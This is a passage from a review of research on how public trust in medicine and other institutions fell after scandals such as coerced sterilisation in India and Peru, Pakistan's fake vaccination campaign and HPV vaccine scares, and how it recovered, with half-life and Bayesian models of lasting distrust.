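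Pelras and Renk (2022), in *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations*, study what happened over the next few years. They measure coercion by how far each state exceeded the central government's target for it. They then use a 1982 rural survey to compare children born after April 1976 with their own older siblings. This controls for anything about a mother that does not change, such as her religion or her general opinion of doctors.

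The later children were 14 percentage points less likely to have had any vaccine in a state that performed twice its target number of sterilisations than in a state that just met its target. Among the older children, 84 percent had had at least one. The estimates for hospital births and for the triple vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough are also negative but could be due to chance. The study compares only 16 states, so it is hard to be sure of anything but large effects. The published version, *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (2023), measures sterilisations by district instead and also finds a substantial fall, especially in vaccination.

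The children born after the campaign were at most six years old at the time of the survey, so some of their parents may have been delaying vaccination rather than refusing it. Pelras and Renk say they cannot rule out that parents in the most coercive states delayed more, in which case part of the loss was temporary.

The economist Pramod Kumar Sur has tried to measure the campaign's effects four decades later. Indira Gandhi's son Sanjay drove it from Delhi, and his influence was strongest in nearby states, so Sur uses a state capital's distance from Delhi as an instrument for coercion. *Understanding Vaccine Hesitancy* (Sur 2022) estimates that an average level of excess sterilisation lowered the share of vaccinations that young children had completed in 2015–16 by 8.1 percentage points, against an average of 32.1 percent. *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur 2021)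 applies the same method to clinics and hospitals and finds that households were 18.6 percentage points less likely to use public ones, against an average of 44.2 percent.

Sur shows that distance from Delhi did not predict sterilisations before 1976, or a state's income or population growth. But states near Delhi differ from the rest in other ways that could affect health care. Pelras and Renk found that mothers in the high-coercion states tended to have less schooling and to marry younger. Sur's method also implies that the campaign raised the risk of a child dying before the age of five by 2.7 percentage points, when the average risk was 4.5 percent. Events in 1976 are very unlikely to account for more than half of child deaths in 2015. Distance from Delhi probably also reflects other problems of northern India, which would make all three of his estimates too large.

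People may also avoid public clinics because the clinics are bad. Households in the more coercive states were more likely to give "poor quality of care" as their reason. Sur reads this as a legacy of distrust, but some households may simply be describing the care they received.

### Vaccination after scandals in Pakistan and Nigeria

The evidence from Pakistan is about people's first reaction to a scandal. In March 2011 Shakil Afridi, a Pakistani doctor working for the CIA, hired health workers to vaccinate children in Abbottabad against hepatitis B. The workers did not know that the aim was to get DNA from the children in Osama bin Laden's compound, and it is still unclear whether they got any. *The Guardian* revealed the ruse on 11 July 2011. The Taliban then told Pakistanis that health workers were American spies and that the polio vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

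Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compare children born early enough to have had their vaccinations before July 2011 with those born later. They also compare districts by their support for Islamist parties, whose voters mostly sympathised with the Taliban and were more likely to hear and believe the propaganda. After the disclosure, vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 percent in a district at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to one at the 10th. Polio cases also rose, with 0.8 more in a district for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, enough to double the average.

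The government held as many vaccination drives in the Islamist districts as elsewhere, so parents must have become less willing to use them. Parents also took sick children to formally trained doctors less often and relied more on informal ones. Vaccination fell more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccine would make girls infertile.

The Taliban might have attacked vaccines anyway, but the ruse gave them a true story to tell. Vaccination fell most in districts where many people distrusted the mainstream media or did not follow it, so parents probably heard much of the news from religious leaders and by word of mouth. Some parents may also have feared the Taliban rather than the vaccines, although Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann find some evidence against this. Like the Tuskegee estimate, this one leaves out any loss of trust that everyone shared.

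In 1996 Pfizer tested a new antibiotic on children during a meningitis epidemic in the northern Nigerian city of Kano. Archibong and Annan found that vaccination rates fell after later news that the trial had been unethical, according to Leon-Ciliotta and colleagues. Communities in northern Nigeria also boycotted the polio vaccine, and Lowes and Montero note that a large polio outbreak followed. The trial may not have been the only cause of the boycott, because rumours that the polio vaccine sterilises children have also spread in India and Pakistan, where the trial played no part.

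The table sets the cases side by side. Effects are in percentage points unless it says otherwise.

| Place | Harm | Main result | When measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | Forced injections, 1921–1956 | Vaccination 5.8 lower and blood-test refusals 5.4 higher after 15 years of visits | About 40 to 60 years after the campaigns | Teams chose where to go, and there are no data from before |
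| Peru | Alleged forced sterilisation, 1996–2000 | Contraceptive use 4.7 lower | Up to 2017, at least 16 years after disclosure | Affected areas may have been falling behind anyway |
| India, short term | Coerced sterilisation, 1976–77 | Chance of having had any vaccine 14 lower where a state doubled its target | Up to six years after | Only 16 states, and some parents may have delayed |
| India, long term | The same | Vaccination 8.1 lower | About 39 years after | Distance from Delhi may reflect other differences |
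| Pakistan | Fake vaccination campaign, 2011 | Vaccination 23 to 39 percent lower in strongly Islamist districts, relative to others | Children born around the time of disclosure | The effects of the ruse and of Taliban propaganda are mixed |
| Nigeria | Unethical drug trial, 1996 | Vaccination lower | After disclosure | Other rumours about vaccines |

### Distrust of medicine or of government

In Central Africa, distrust seems to have stayed within medicine. Lowes and Montero used surveys of how much people in Cameroon and Gabon trusted their neighbours, the police, the courts, parliament and religious leaders, among others. People whose areas had received many visits trusted all of these about as much as anyone else. The surveys had no question about doctors, so the evidence that people distrusted medicine comes from behaviour, namely the blood tests, the vaccinations and the failed health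 projects.

Distrust still spread from one part of medicine to another. In 2011, some parents avoided measles vaccines even though the vaccines were safe and the nurses offering them had nothing to do with the colonial teams.

In Peru, vaccination hardly changed. Of the vaccines that León-Ciliotta and colleagues examined separately, only the one against tuberculosis, which babies usually get soon after birth, became less common in the affected municipalities. Women there avoided contraception and maternity care, the services closest to the original abuse. They also became clearly more mistrustful of the public administration, and probably of the government and the courts, but their mistrust of Congress and the political parties did not clearly change.

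India looks more like Peru than like Central Africa. Sur finds that people in the states with the most coercion had less confidence in government hospitals and doctors and more in private ones. Most private providers in India, though, have no formal medical qualifications. Voters in those states were also more likely to turn against Indira Gandhi's party in the elections that followed.

The difference may depend on whether the government responsible still existed. The colonial government that sent the teams into Cameroonian villages is gone, but injections are still in use. In Peru and India, the state that had sterilised people was still running the clinics, and patients who could pay could go elsewhere. This explanation is a guess from three cases, and the surveys in Cameroon and Gabon were too small to rule out a slight loss of trust in government.

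### People like the victims or disappointed supporters

After the Tuskegee disclosure, the men who had most in common with the victims reacted most. Central Africa partly fits this pattern, since people whose own ethnic group had received many visits were more likely to refuse a blood test. India fits it less well. Near Tuskegee mainly the less educated reacted, but Pelras and Renk find that in India's more coercive states the better educated, who were more likely to follow the news, became less likely to vaccinate their children than similar people elsewhere.

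Peru does not fit this pattern. Almost half of the registered victims spoke Quechua, an indigenous language, but Quechua-speaking women did not reduce their use of contraceptives or maternity care after 2001. Rural women reacted less than urban women, and women with little schooling reacted no more than others. Almost all of the decline occurred in municipalities where Fujimori's party had won an above-average share of the vote in 1998. León-Ciliotta and colleagues conclude that his supporters felt let down when they learned what his government had done. His party also lost more votes in municipalities with more victims.

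This finding has two weaknesses. The economists know how each municipality voted but not how each woman did, so the women who stopped going to the clinic may not have been the ones who had supported Fujimori. And when the economists tested political support and the rival explanations in a single equation, political support still predicted the fall in maternity care but no longer predicted the fall in contraceptive use.

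Even so, there is good reason to expect something like it, because people who already distrust a clinic have less trust to lose. A Quechua-speaking woman whose neighbour had been sterilised against her will in 1997 may have stopped going to the clinic that year, long before the newspapers reported the story. A woman in Lima who had voted for Fujimori and believed his ministers would have first learned of the sterilisations in 2001. Her reaction would appear in the estimates as an effect of the disclosure, while the first woman's distrust would already be in the baseline.

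## How quickly confidence returned after vaccine, organ-donation, nuclear and data scandals

The studies from Peru and Central Africa suggest that distrust can last 17 years or more, but they can't show how fast it faded. Other scandals hit services that publish yearly figures, such as vaccination programmes and organ donation, so researchers can date the lowest point and measure how long the recovery took.

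The simplest model assumes that the loss shrinks by the same proportion every year:

$$D(t) = D_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

$D_0$ is the initial loss, $t$ is the number of years since then, $D(t)$ is the loss that remains, and $h$ is the half-life. After $2h$ years, a quarter of the loss remains. If some people never come back, the loss shrinks towards a permanent part, $P$, rather than towards zero:

$$D(t) = P + (D_0 - P) \times 2^{-t/h}$$

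In this version, $h$ is the half-life of the part that does recover.

### A vaccine scare in Denmark

Human papillomavirus (HPV) is the main cause of cervical cancer, and the vaccine against it works best if given before girls become sexually active. Denmark added the vaccine to its childhood programme in 2009, and about 95 percent of eligible girls started the course. From February 2013, newspapers ran stories about serious side effects. In March 2015, the channel TV2 broadcast a documentary about young women who believed the vaccine had made them ill. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that coverage fell to 47 percent in 2016 and recovered to 89 percent by 2024.

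The loss was therefore 48 percentage points in 2016 and 6 points eight years later. Putting these figures into the first formula gives:

$$6 = 48 \times 2^{-8/h}$$

Going from 48 to 6 takes three halvings, so the half-life is 8 ÷ 3, or about 2.7 years.

Two figures aren't enough to distinguish a slow but complete recovery from a fast but incomplete one. If 5 of the 48 points were lost permanently, the second formula would give a half-life of only 1.5 years. Other Danish data suggest that most of the recovery came early. According to *Vaccination against HPV*, the number of girls starting the course doubled in 2017 and rose by another 20 percent in 2018. In 2019 it reached 36,560, more than the roughly 33,000 girls born in a typical year. These counts include older girls who were catching up, so they overstate coverage among the youngest. Even so, Denmark had probably recovered half of its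 loss by about 2018. Ellingson and colleagues describe uptake as back to its old level by 2025, so the permanent loss may be close to zero.

The recovery time also depends on when counting starts. The formula assumes a sudden loss, but Danish vaccination coverage took three years to reach its lowest point. It had regained half of the loss about two years after that point, or about five years after the first critical articles. The longer figure is more relevant to the girls who missed the vaccine. Ellingson and colleagues cite a modelling study that estimated their number at more than 26,000.

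The Danish health authorities, the Danish Cancer Society and the Danish Medical Association launched a joint campaign in May 2017, before the recovery. It was aimed at parents who had put off deciding about the vaccine, and relied heavily on the stories of women who had had cervical cancer or its early stages. The share of parents in doubt fell from 38 percent before the campaign to 14 percent in 2019, and the share who rejected the vaccine fell from 16 to 5 percent. Newspapers and broadcasters had also become less hostile by then, which may have helped as much as the campaign.

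Investigators found no link between the vaccine and the women's illnesses, so the authorities could honestly tell parents that the vaccine had been safe all along. No one could honestly have told Black Americans the same about the Tuskegee study.

### Ireland and the effect of the pandemic

Ireland had a similar scare two years later. Parent groups spread claims of long-term side effects on social media, which the health service did not use at the time, and a television documentary followed in December 2015. *A qualitative study of parental views of HPV vaccination in Ireland* reports that uptake fell from 87 percent in the 2014–15 school year to 72 percent in 2015–16 and 51 percent in 2016–17. Ellingson and colleagues put the lowest figure at 55 percent.

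In July 2017 the Irish Cancer Society formed an alliance of some three dozen organisations to support the vaccine. When the health service consulted parents, they said they wanted more time to read about the vaccine. Schools began sending leaflets home in April, several months before the injections, and the vaccination teams moved their visits to September or October. Laura Brennan, who had cervical cancer, campaigned for the vaccine until her death in 2019.

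Uptake had recovered to 74 percent by 2023–24, according to *A qualitative evaluation of a STEAM (Science, technology, engineering, arts, and mathematics) peer-education programme*. The loss in uptake shrank from 36 points to 13 in seven years, which implies a half-life of nearly five years.

This half-life is probably too long. In the United Kingdom, the scares never reduced coverage, but the share of girls vaccinated in their first year of secondary school fell from 82–85 percent in 2018–19 to 72–75 percent in 2023–24. *Development of an intervention for middle adolescents (15–17 years old)* dates that decline to the COVID-19 pandemic. If the pandemic also lowered Ireland's coverage by about ten points, the scare accounts for only three points of the remaining loss, and the half-life drops to about two years, close to the Danish one.

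### Japan's suspended recommendation

HPV vaccination fell much more steeply in Japan. About 70 to 80 percent of girls in the target ages were getting the vaccine in March 2013, when the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported on a teenager who had trouble walking and doing arithmetic after her injections. A victims' group formed the same month, and videos of girls with uncontrollable movements spread widely. In June, the health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine, and coverage fell below 1 percent within a year.

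*Web-Based Video Intervention and Associated Factors* notes that the vaccine stayed in the national immunisation programme, but the ministry stopped urging girls to have it. A government committee had found no safety problem in May 2013, and in December it again concluded that the vaccine had not caused the symptoms. Newspapers responded with headlines such as "Committee Says It's All in Their Head", and the ministry kept its recommendation suspended. It resumed the recommendation only in April 2022, along with a three-year catch-up programme for those born between 1997 and 2007. Coverage reached 39 percent in 2024.

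If the earlier level was 75 percent, Japan recovered half its loss in 2024. That was eleven years after the suspension and nine years after the lowest yearly figure, but only two years after the ministry changed its policy. The first two intervals mostly reflect how long the government waited. Nobody knows how many parents would have accepted the vaccine in 2016 if the state had recommended it, so the Japanese data don't show how long parents' distrust took to halve.

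Distrust did matter indirectly, because public pressure helped to keep the suspension going. Doctors can talk to mothers who fear the vaccine, but only the ministry, which feared newspaper coverage, could lift the suspension.

Cumulative figures would make the recovery look even slower. In the city of Osaka, the share of eligible girls who had ever received a dose was 69.5 percent in the financial year 2011, 17.4 percent in 2020 and 21.6 percent in 2022, according to *Area Socioeconomic Status, Vaccination Access, and Female Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*. These shares include everyone who passed through the target ages during the suspension, so they would stay low for years even if every 12-year-old in the city were now vaccinated.

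### Organ donation in Germany

In 2012, Germans learned that some doctors had falsified patient data to move their patients up the organ waiting list, which pushed other patients down it. The number of deceased organ donors then fell. *Effectiveness of Organ Donation Information Campaigns in Germany* gives the figures for 2012 and 2013, and implies about 1,200 donors in 2011. The later figures come from *Jahresbericht Organspende und Transplantation in Deutschland 2025* (2026), the annual report of Deutsche Stiftung Organtransplantation, the foundation that coordinates donation.

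| Year | Deceased donors |
|---|---|
| 2011 | about 1,200 |
| 2012 | 1,046 |
| 2013 | 876 |
| 2016 | 857 |
| 2017 | 797 |
| 2018 | 955 |
| 2019 | 932 |
| 2020 | 913 |
| 2021 | 933 |
| 2022 | 869 |
| 2023 | 965 |
| 2024 | 953 |
| 2025 | 985 |

Half recovery would mean about 1,000 donors a year, and Germany had not quite reached that by 2025. Taken at face value, the figures since 2017 imply a half-life of nearly nine years. DIATRA (2026), a non-profit publisher on transplantation, reported 194 donors in January and February 2026, up from 163 in the same months of 2025, but two months are too few to establish a trend.

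But the decline began before the scandal, so distrust probably does not explain most of it. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* dates its start to 2010, when Germany had 15.5 donors per million people. Surveys also found little change in attitudes. The share of people with a donor card rose from 11 or 12 percent around 2000 to 36 percent in 2018, according to *Attitudes and knowledge about post-mortem organ donation*. So many people would probably not have signed up if they thought the system was corrupt.

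Hospitals seem to be a large part of the reason donations fell. Between 2010 and 2015, the number of potential donors rose by 13.9 percent while actual donations fell by 32.3 percent, according to an analysis of 112 million hospital admissions cited in *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions in patients*. The analysis attributes the decline to hospitals' failure to identify potential donors. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* also argues that the scandal poorly explains the decline. The dip in 2022 also has a different likely cause, a shortage of intensive care, according to *Post-COVID-19 pandemic organ donation activities in Germany*.

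The recovery also seems to have come from hospitals reporting more possible donors, not from families changing their minds. The foundation's *Postmortale Organspende in Deutschland* (2025) shows that hospitals contacted the foundation about possible donors 24.8 percent more often in the first ten months of 2018, when donor numbers rose by 15.6 percent.

Still, the scandal probably did some damage. Donor numbers fell by 13 percent in 2012 and by 16 percent in 2013, faster than expected from the earlier decline. Surveys may also miss reluctance that people feel only when asked about donation at the bedside. In the first ten months of 2025, only 53 percent of decisions favoured donation. When relatives did not know the dead person's wishes and had to decide by their own values, 23 percent agreed. Some hospital staff may also have become reluctant to raise the subject, which surveys of the public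 would not detect. The published totals are not enough to separate these effects.

Politicians responded mostly by giving people information. From November 2012, a revised law required health insurers to inform their members about donation. In 2020, parliament approved an online register but rejected a bill to make everyone a donor unless they opted out. The register opened in March 2024, and about 474,000 people had used it by the time of the foundation's annual report. At that rate, it would hold the wishes of only 3.5 percent of adults after ten years.

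### Nuclear power in Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and more than 100,000 people left their homes. The accident did real harm and cast doubt on the regulators who had approved the plant's defences.

Japanese support for nuclear power before and after the Fukushima accident is hard to compare because pollsters changed their question. In a 2009 survey by Japan's Cabinet Office, about 60 percent of people wanted the country to expand nuclear power. After the accident, the power companies shut down their reactors, and *Asahi Shimbun* began asking whether they should restart them. Support for restarting was around 30 percent for most of the 2010s. It rose to 38 percent in February 2022 and to 51 percent in February 2023, the first majority in the newspaper's polls since the accident.

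Treating the two questions as equivalent puts half recovery at about 45 percent support, a level reached some twelve years after the accident. Also counting the people who in 2009 wanted to keep nuclear power at its existing level raises the threshold above 50 percent, and support in 2023 fell just short of that. The timing is only a rough guide in either case.

Public support for nuclear power in Japan stayed low for years after the country set up a new, more independent regulator in 2012. Support jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine and fuel prices rose, and it had recovered by 2023. It is unclear whether trust recovered too, because some people may have changed their minds to lower their electricity bills while trusting the reactors no more than before.

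### Health records in England

The English health-data cases concern consent more than injury. In 2014 the National Health Service (NHS) planned a national database called care.data to collect patients' records from their family doctors (GPs). Patients could opt out of having their records used for research and planning. The NHS later dropped the plan, largely because the public did not trust it. In May 2021 the government announced another central database of GP records, and privacy campaigners again urged people to opt out.

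No opt-out figures exist from before care.data, because the right to opt out began only in January 2014. The table uses the number of people who barred national bodies from sharing their data. It draws on *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018), *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024), and two official pages, NHS Digital's *[MI] National Data Opt-out, May 2023* (2023) and NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out*.

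| Date | Share of registered patients who had opted out |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | 2.17% |
| December 2017 | 2.39% |
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% |
| November 2021 | 5.39% |
| May 2023 | 5.35% |
| November 2024 | 5.40% |

More than 1.3 million people opted out in June 2021 alone. On 21 July, Healthwatch Milton Keynes' *NHS data collection* (2021) reported that the government had halted the scheme indefinitely and that a minister had admitted mistakes. The government also promised not to restart it until it could delete the data of people who opted out later. None of this brought people back, so the half-life under the formula is infinite.

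Some of these people may be less worried now than they were in 2021. An opt-out stays on a patient's record, even after death, unless the patient changes it, so people who have stopped worrying are still counted. Vaccination figures, by contrast, reflect the decisions of a new group of parents each year, many of whom barely remember the scare. The number of new opt-outs is a better measure of current alarm in England, and it fell from over a million in a month to a net figure of almost zero by 2022.

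In 2018 the NHS wrote to patients who had opted out to tell them about a new system. *Opt out rates over time* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, describes the letters as a request to opt back in and notes that the monthly totals kept rising. Some of that rise came from converting old opt-outs to the new system. But there were 1.60 million opt-outs in July 2018 and 1.65 million in May 2021, so not many people can have opted back in.

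Surveys do not settle how distrustful patients who opt out are. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that 64 percent of people who said they had opted out were confident that the NHS protects their data well, compared with 52 percent on average. However, medConfidential points out that about 20 percent of people believe they have opted out, several times the true share, so most of the respondents who said they had opted out probably had not. The group also cites polls in which the share of people who would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the rules rose from around 40 percent in 2014 to nearly 50 percent in 2025.

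Opt-outs are now rising again, this time over Palantir, the American company that runs the Federated Data Platform, which connects NHS data. In July 2026, NHS England admitted that its paperwork had not disclosed that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data (Stan (2026), *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*). In an August letter to members of parliament, the health minister James Frith said that about 60,000 more people had opted out in four months, and expressed concern about mistrust of Palantir. He attributed the rise to media interest, not to anything the programme had done (Stanciuc (2026), *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). The increase is only about 0.1 percent of the population. In November the government still kept Palantir in the NHS until 2029. Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) calls this a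 missed opportunity to rebuild confidence.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Cause | Level before | Worst level | Latest level | Half recovered | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV vaccine, Denmark | Unfounded scare | 95% | 47% (2016) | 89% (2024) | By about 2018 | National campaign |
| HPV vaccine, Ireland | Unfounded scare | 87% | 51% (2016–17) | 74% (2023–24) | By 2023–24 at the latest | Alliance of health groups, more time for parents |
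| HPV vaccine, Japan | Unfounded scare, then suspended recommendation | 70–80% | 0% (2015) | 39% (2024) | 2024 | Government resumed its recommendation |
| Organ donors, Germany | Real falsification of patient data | About 1,200 | 797 (2017) | 985 (2025) | Not by 2025 | Hospitals reported more possible donors |
| Nuclear power, Japan | Real accident | About 60% for expansion | About 30% for restarts | 51% for restarts (2023) | About 2023, on a different question | Higher fuel prices |
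| Health records, England (share opted out) | Unpopular data plan | 2.77% | About 5.4% (from late 2021) | About 5.5% (2026) | No recovery | Plan halted, without effect on the total |

The two quickest recoveries followed scares that the evidence did not support. Trust may return faster when no real harm occurred, but the measures of trust also differ between cases. A vaccination programme gets a new group of 12-year-olds every year, whereas England's opt-out register keeps old decisions.

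These cases are also not a fair sample of scandals, because people remember and study the ones that did lasting damage. Ellingson and colleagues excluded the United Kingdom from their comparison of HPV scares because its coverage never fell. An average over the countries they included would therefore exaggerate the effect of a typical scare.

The national case studies may give vaccination campaigns too much credit for the recoveries, because the experts who wrote them had all worked on the programmes. Campaigns also tend to start when vaccination rates are at their lowest, and by then newspapers may already have lost interest, so rates could have risen without any campaign.

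In 2014, girls in two Brazilian states fell ill after HPV vaccination, and doctors later attributed both outbreaks to psychological causes. In São Paulo, specialists investigated promptly and vaccination coverage held up. In Acre, the health ministry did not order an investigation until 2019 and ran no communication campaign, and coverage fell from 100 percent in 2015 to 42 percent in 2023. The faster response may well explain the difference, but São Paulo is also much richer and has more doctors. Randomised tests of ways to repair trust avoid this problem because people are assigned to a response by chance.

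## Why distrust persists or fades

Danish parents returned to the HPV vaccine within a few years of the scare, but people in Central Africa were still refusing blood tests about half a century after the forced injections ended. Four processes could explain such differences: people learn from later experience, they avoid the technology and so miss the chance to learn, they pick up distrust from parents and neighbours, or new harms renew their distrust. These processes often operate together, but each leaves a different pattern in the data and calls for a different remedy.

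### Learning from experience

Suppose a patient remembers her dealings with doctors as a number of good outcomes, $\alpha$, and a number of bad ones, $\beta$. Her trust is the share that were good:

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, a standard Bayesian tool for estimating an unknown chance of success from past successes and failures. In the invented example below, the patient learns of a harm that counts as much to her as ten bad outcomes, and all her later visits go well.

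| Point in time | Good | Bad | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harm | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Just after she learns of it | 8 | 12 | 0.40 |
| After 10 good visits | 18 | 12 | 0.60 |
| After 20 good visits | 28 | 12 | 0.70 |
| After 40 good visits | 48 | 12 | 0.80 |

At four visits a year, she needs five years to get back to 0.70, and at two visits a year she needs ten. She recovers half of the loss after ten visits, so the half-life of her distrust is two and a half years at four visits a year and five years at two. If people learn this way, time alone does not restore trust, and those who use a service most should recover first.

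The half-life also depends on whose trust the patient's is compared with. A woman who never heard of the harm and had the same 20 good visits would have a trust level of 28/30, or 0.93. The gap between the two women starts at 0.40 and takes about 27 good visits to halve. A difference-in-differences study, which measures this gap, would therefore find a longer half-life than a survey that followed only people who had heard of the harm.

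Trust also falls less when a patient has more experience before the harm. A patient who starts with 80 good and 20 bad outcomes also has a trust of 0.80, but the same harm lowers it only to 0.73. Alsan and Wanamaker use a related model in their appendix to explain why some men reacted less than others to the news from Tuskegee. In their model, people do not know whether most doctors are trustworthy or most are not. Some see a doctor when young, for example in the army, and update their belief based on how he treats them. Years later, the Tuskegee disclosure is evidence that most doctors are not trustworthy.

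To put numbers on it, suppose that seven doctors in ten are trustworthy if the world is good and three in ten if it is bad, and that every man starts out 60 percent sure that it is good. For a man who has never seen a doctor, Bayes' rule gives the following belief after the disclosure:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.6}{0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4} = 0.39$$

If a man's army doctor treated him well, his belief had already risen to 78 percent, and the news lowers it back to 60 percent. If his army doctor treated him badly, his belief ends up at 22 percent. Men go to the doctor only if their belief exceeds a threshold, which is higher when a visit costs more. With a threshold of 50 percent, only the men who had a good experience keep going.

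Earlier care protects trust on average only if most of it was good. If the world is good, seven in ten of the experienced men had a trustworthy doctor, and their average belief after the disclosure is 48 percent, compared with 39 percent for the inexperienced men. If the world is bad, experience lowers the average to 33 percent.

The main evidence for this account is that Black veterans reacted less to the disclosure than other Black men. Alsan and Wanamaker also cite the weaker reaction among Black women, who had more contact with doctors when young, but women had another reason to react less because the victims were men. The result for veterans is also open to question, since they may have stayed in care because they could use veterans' hospitals.

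In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) fitted the counting model to trust ratings from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones in a laboratory for about an hour. The drones searched images for threats and made mistakes, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. When the model received a new rating every ten trials, its predictions were off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, a smaller error than two older models produced. Trust changed a lot at first and then settled, but four participants reported almost no trust throughout, regardless of how the drones performed. Because nobody deceived the participants, the experiment is better evidence about competence violations than about integrity violations.

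### Bad news and good news

In the worked example, one harm counts for as much as ten bad visits. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is lopsided in this way, slow to build and quick to destroy. He and his colleagues had asked people how much each of 45 hypothetical news items about a nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalysed the answers. On a scale of up to 7 in each direction, people said bad news would lower their trust by 4.73 on average and good news would raise it by 3.07.

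That makes one piece of bad news worth about one and a half pieces of good news, a much smaller imbalance than the claim suggests. The items also differed in seriousness. The bad ones included falsified records and employees drunk on the job, while one of the good ones was that the plant gave money to local charities. Guo and Yang also found that failures usually moved trust more than successes, even though the failures they studied were only missed threats and false alarms, which are less shocking than falsified records.

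Some of the imbalance comes from what people already think of the industry. When Eiser and White attributed the same 12 events to either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry, bad news weighed more for nuclear power, but good news weighed more for pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed less negatively. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news still counted for more among people in the middle, so Slovic's claim seems to hold best for them.

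Existing trust can also protect an industry from very bad news. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the 1986 Chernobyl accident and questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition grew only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

The same habit slows recovery among people who already distrust. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found that people who distrusted the nuclear industry rated good news about it as less positive than others did. If the patient in the example gives each good visit half as much weight, she needs 40 visits instead of 20 to get back to 0.70. After a deception she may discount the visits even more, because a dishonest doctor can also be pleasant.

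### Staying away

In the worked example, the patient keeps seeing doctors. Suppose instead that she goes only when her trust is at least 0.50. After the harm it is 0.40. Four good visits would raise it to 12/24, or 0.50, but she never makes them, so her trust stays at 0.40 however much the doctors improve.

Someone who wrongly distrusts a clinic stays away and so doesn't discover the mistake, whereas someone who trusts it too much goes back and finds out. Undeserved distrust can therefore last indefinitely without anyone being irrational. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. People who merely go less often also correct their mistakes too slowly, as Denrell argues in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*.

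Denrell and March add that the bias is weaker when people learn slowly or remember badly. A patient who half forgets a scandal may try the clinic again and find that it has changed. But forgetful patients also go back to clinics that have not changed, so removing the bias has a drawback.

In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) tested whether distrust persists because people don't learn how those they refused to trust would have behaved. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money. According to *The Trust Gap*, 120 people took part, each with €7.50. They greatly underestimated how many strangers would honour their trust, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Some participants then learned how every stranger behaved, including those they had refused to trust. They became less cynical than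 participants who learned only about the strangers they had trusted and those who learned nothing. The experiment isolates the missing information as a cause of distrust, although the stakes were small and none of the strangers had hurt anyone.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less direct. In Cameroon and Gabon, people in areas that the French teams had frequently visited used clinics less than people elsewhere who lived just as near to one. This is consistent with avoidance, but it doesn't show whether the clinics deserved more trust than they got.

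Because of avoidance, people whose trust stays just above their threshold should keep using a service and regain trust, while those who fall just below it should never return. The total loss of trust would then shrink quickly at first and level off above zero, which could explain the permanent part, $P$, in the half-life formula. Recovery should also be faster in services that people cannot easily put off, such as emergency care, than in vaccination or check-ups.

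### Parents and neighbours

A patient who stays away can still hear about other people's visits. *TIP* (2023) extends the counting model so that a person's trust in a robot also changes with what teammates report about it. If the patient in the example gives a neighbour's good visit half the weight of one of her own, hearing about eight such visits would raise her trust to 0.50 and she would go back. Bad accounts spread in the same way and can reach children born after the harm. The model assumes that teammates report their trust truthfully, which is doubtful for village gossip and even more doubtful for the Taliban.

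Lowes and Montero tested for this kind of transmission in Cameroon, using a 2004 survey that recorded people's ethnic group and whether they refused a blood test. The French teams had stopped work 48 years earlier, so most respondents were too young to remember the injections. For each respondent, the economists calculated how often the teams had visited that person's own ethnic group and how often they had visited the other groups living in the same place.

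On average, about 12 percent of people refused. People whose own group the teams had visited every year were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to refuse than people whose group the teams had never visited. The same difference in the visit history of other nearby groups was associated with an increase in refusal of 3 to 6 percentage points.

The larger figure for people's own group suggests that parents pass distrust on to their children. It doesn't prove this, because people also share songs, stories and many friends with others in their group. The figure for the other groups suggests that neighbours matter as well, though places where the neighbours' groups had many visits may differ in other ways. The data can't show which effect is larger. They cover only 25 ethnic groups, so neither estimate is statistically significant by the usual standard, and the difference between them could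 be due to chance.

Interviews show how families or communities might pass down a story. In *They don't care to study it*, a study of people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and their caregivers, Black participants described what they had heard about Tuskegee as children. One patient hoped that the treatment was not another such experiment in which doctors were withholding a cure. Some white participants had never heard of the Tuskegee study. But hearing a story does not always lead to distrust, and the 1998 survey found no sign that parents near Tuskegee had passed their distrust on to their children.

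If distrust passes from person to person, people who never experienced the harm should also show it, and their distrust should follow their relatives' and neighbours' history more closely than their own. Plain learning and avoidance cannot produce this pattern, because both start from something that happened to the person or that they found out for themselves.

### New harms

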